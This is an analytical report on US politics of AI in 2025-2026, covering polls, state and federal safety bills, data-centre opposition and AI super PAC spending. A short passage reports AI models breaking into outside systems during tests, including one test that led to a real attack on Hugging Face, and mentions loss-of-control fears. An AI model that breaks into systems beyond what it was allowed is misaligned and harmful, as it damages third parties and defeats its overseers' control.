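The clearest record of the change comes from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project that asks Americans to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. In December 2025, 7% chose AI. According to its report *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share was 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest rise of any issue that year.

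The December survey in Navigator Research's *Navigator Update 12.18.2025* (2025) covered 1,000 registered voters and listed 22 issues. If everyone chose five and all 22 were equally popular, each would get about 23%. AI therefore rose from far below average to roughly average, level with crime and taxes. Inflation and the cost of living got 61%.

Other polls from the same autumn produced figures from under 1% to 56%, mainly because they asked different questions. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), registered voters rated 16 issues one at a time. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which respondents named the single most important issue. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports an exit poll that asked how much AI and data centres had mattered.

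| Poll (2026) | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Are AI and data centres the most important issue in your vote for Congress? | Under 1% |
| Navigator, October | Is AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress? | 21% |
| Pew, published in October | Is AI "very important" to your vote? | 44% |
| Exit poll, November | Were AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in your vote? | 56% |

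These results are compatible because many voters took AI into account but hardly any put it first. The exit poll probably overstates how decisive AI was, because voters can call any number of issues major factors. In April, only 6% of the senior congressional staff surveyed in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues. The majority were probably right, but an issue can decide a close race without being in most voters' top three.

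### What they were worried about

Much of the new concern was about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reported that opposition to having one nearby rose from 32% in December to 58% in September. The main worries were higher energy bills (44%) and the use of scarce water (38%). People can have both worries without thinking that AI is powerful.

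Others feared for jobs. In March, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier, according to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026). Democrats also campaigned on protecting children from chatbots, some of which had given fatal advice. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) compared their campaign to the one against tobacco companies in the 1990s.

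Concern about losing control of AI was also widespread when pollsters asked about it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. When Navigator asked people in October to choose their two biggest concerns about AI, 44% chose safety and security, compared with 35% each for the economy and for society. But the safety and security category covered scams and cyberattacks as well as "AI threatening humanity", so the figure doesn't show how many people were thinking of extinction. In a CNBC survey summarised in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, 52% of registered voters said companies should pause developing advanced AI until Congress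 passes rules.

However, candidates mostly talked about data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) found that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia took hard-line positions against data centres in their platforms. This fits the message tests in which extinction did worse than more familiar harms. But voters' views on data centres were connected to their views on AI's risks. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), people who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one.

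### What drew attention to AI

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. In July an OpenAI test led to a real attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By September Anthropic had disclosed four tests in which its Claude models broke into outside systems, and Meta and Google had confirmed similar intrusions, as CNN and The Indian Express reported.

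Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and accused the leading AI companies in a post of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Well-known scientists had given similar odds for years without drawing as much attention. This time the warning came from people who worked at a leading company, and it followed a summer of incidents that made it easier to believe.

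Navigator's measure rose by only four points between December and August, a period that included both Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face, and then by ten points in the next two months. The early events therefore seem to have alarmed officials more than voters. Coxon's resignation and the election campaign both fit the timing of the later jump. Axios also points out that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before they heard much about extinction.

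### The attempt to block state laws

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on most state AI laws into Donald Trump's budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban. Polls suggest that few voters were thinking about AI then, so organised opponents did not need wide public attention to defeat the industry in its biggest fight of the year.

The idea of overriding state AI laws returned in November 2025, and Weigel found Republicans openly split over it. House Republican leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill, then gave up. In December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and the threat of withholding federal money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws it considered too burdensome.

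Each new federal proposal to override state AI rules offered AI companies less. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says the 2025 ban would have replaced state rules with "essentially nothing". In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for only three years, and in return companies would have had to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and accept independent audits. The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced on 23 July, would override only state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports.

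This is good evidence that companies opposed to regulation were losing bargaining power. But most of the change came before Navigator recorded its big jump, and Trahan credited Mythos, whose abilities had persuaded her to support a bill.

Meanwhile, states had passed their own AI laws. California's governor vetoed the safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 but signed a lighter successor, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. By mid-September, California had added two more laws on assessing and auditing AI. Neither includes the "kill switch" provision of SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through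 2026 midterms and beyond*).

Almost all of the period's binding safety laws therefore passed before most voters took an interest. That supports the case for working quietly, although Culpepper would expect low public attention to favour the companies. It did to some extent, since the laws that passed were milder than the bill the governor had vetoed.

### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act had six sponsors, three from each party. Any developer that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and larger companies would also need annual audits. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for an initial 45 days after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe. Fines could reach $10 million a day.

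In the Senate, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated a separate bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that sources considered it the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Even at the height of public attention, much of the drafting was done quietly, with companies and advocacy groups already commenting on a draft that the public had not seen.

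These talks give Alfour some support, because senior Republicans were willing to discuss catastrophe in public. But Cruz described the subject as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which is narrower than the loss of control Alfour wants lawmakers to hear about. Bernie Sanders went further. He and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already proposed halting data centre construction, and in September he planned a second bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development.

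Congress had passed none of these bills by early December.

| Measure | Main effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 ban in the budget bill | Block most state AI laws for ten years | Removed by the Senate |
| SB 1047 (California) | Safety plans, audits and a kill switch | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Published safety plans, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
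| RAISE Act (New York) | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Similar duties, plus annual audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027, audits from 2028 |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Independent assessment of new models, register of auditors | Signed, with the register due by 2029 |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | Halt data centre construction | Introduced but not passed |
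| FRONTIER Act | Federal reporting, audits and emergency powers | Introduced but not passed |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune talks | Rules on catastrophic risks | No law |

Federal bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but to pass laws they will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. According to LaCasse, House Democrats were preparing for a special committee on AI with the power to demand documents and testimony.

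### Why the industry's money retreated

Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. In 2024 one called Fairshake, funded by the cryptocurrency industry, spent nearly $200 million and helped unseat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator sceptical of the industry. Leading the Future, funded partly by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, tried to do the same for AI from August 2025. It wanted one national set of rules in place of state laws.

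Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Bores was far behind when the attacks began, and they gave him publicity as an enemy of the industry. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 by 39% to 35%. The winner had the governor's endorsement, and a group backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him (HR NEWS, 2026), so it is hard to tell how much the AI money affected the result.

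After that the AI groups became more cautious. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from federal records that Leading the Future and its main rival, Public First, had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future still had $34 million in late October, so it was not short of money.

Critics of the AI industry think candidates no longer wanted its help. That is plausible, since Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found in August that people disliked AI companies and thought they had too much influence over lawmakers. Leading the Future's ads also seem to have focused on subjects other than AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one online ad that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting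 Trump's movement and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". The group backed both candidates.

There were other reasons to hold back. newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική* (2026), a Greek version of a MarketWatch article, reports that Brockman and his wife cancelled a second gift of $25 million after criticism from OpenAI staff who favour stricter rules. Leading the Future said money was more effective in primaries, where it could make a candidate's name known, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. A group that wants allies in both parties also has little reason to take sides in a race that could decide control of Congress.

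Leading the Future lost most of the competitive races it entered, including a Senate seat in South Carolina. Those losses are weak evidence about how AI affected the vote, because Democrats did well across the country. Brown returned to the Senate after making data centres central to his campaign. CBS News (2026) found that voters who opposed having a data centre nearby supported him, but he also did well among people who thought the economy was bad.

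Comparing Fairshake with Leading the Future comes close to testing Culpepper's theory, because the two groups used similar methods but the public was much more interested in AI than in cryptocurrency. But the AI industry was also divided, so companies opposed to regulation faced a well-funded rival as well as an angry public. Public First wants tighter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections. By CNBC's count, groups that favoured stronger safeguards spent about $39 million on federal races, compared with $34 million for Leading the Future.

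OpenAI changed its public position too. On 9 September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules and wrote that "the AI policy window is open, for now". This fits Leicht's view that companies will accept moderate rules when they fear something worse. But calling for rules also gives a company more say in writing them, so OpenAI's request is only partly a sign of weakness.

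### The president's change of tone

Between September and November, Trump's tone on AI changed more than his policy. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

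Voters gave Trump a reason to soften his position on AI. In an October poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, a month before the midterms, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling it. But his officials had started to change course much earlier because of Mythos. By June the White House had ordered a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test what advanced models could do in cyberattacks. Public pressure probably affected what Trump said in the autumn more than what his officials did in the spring.

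### Did the parties split?

Democratic and Republican voters differed more over how much AI mattered than over what to do about it. In Pew's poll, 54% of voters supporting Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those supporting Republicans. In Navigator's October survey, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation, even though a Republican president was resisting it. In May, Fox News (2026) found that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

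Data centres were more divisive. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that 85% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans would oppose a data centre in their community. These polls asked different questions, so they can't show whether the gap between the parties grew during the year.

Neither party had clearly made AI its issue by July, when Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither on AI policy. The election may change that. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that voters in battleground areas preferred Democrats on data centres by 21 points. An advocacy group commissioned that poll, but CBS also found that most opponents of data centres voted Democratic. Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) found that midterm voters favoured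 more regulation of AI by 48 points. The question's wording, about protection from AI's "risks and threats", encourages agreement, but the results still give Democrats good reason to campaign on AI again.

Members of both parties in Congress wrote AI bills together while public attention was rising, which the Secret Congress theory would not predict. Passing a bill is a harder test of this cooperation, because someone then gets the credit.

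### Did attention make the rules less precise?

Leicht's prediction was most accurate on data centres. In November voters approved most of the local measures to restrict them, including 21 in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute. The measures ranged from outright bans to ordinary zoning rules. A town that refuses a data centre may protect its water supply, but the company can build elsewhere, and the refusal doesn't affect how the company tests its models. Sanders cited the results as a reason for a national ban. A national ban would affect AI development more, but it would still apply equally to safe and dangerous systems.

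The proposed rules for advanced models became more precise in some ways. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft covered only companies with enough revenue, so a start-up with rich investors and no sales could have trained a powerful model without taking on any of the new duties. The FRONTIER Act closed that gap by basing its minimum duties on computing power. It also cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and specified more exactly which state rules it would replace. But it dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers and did not clearly define "loss of control", one of the events that companies would have to report.

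Vague rules were common before the public paid much attention. Bullock points out that Elon Musk's company xAI can comply with SB 53 by publishing a cursory, general safety plan. The Illinois law requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but lets each company choose and pay its own auditor. Bullock blames the state's limited capacity to run a complicated technical programme, which would be a problem however many voters paid attention.

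Voters also had little to do with the bluntest federal action of the year. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw it from everyone. Officials were worried about a security weakness, but Congress had designed no law for such a case, so they improvised, and the company got no hearing. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would have needed a written finding of imminent danger and would have had to prove their case at an expedited hearing.
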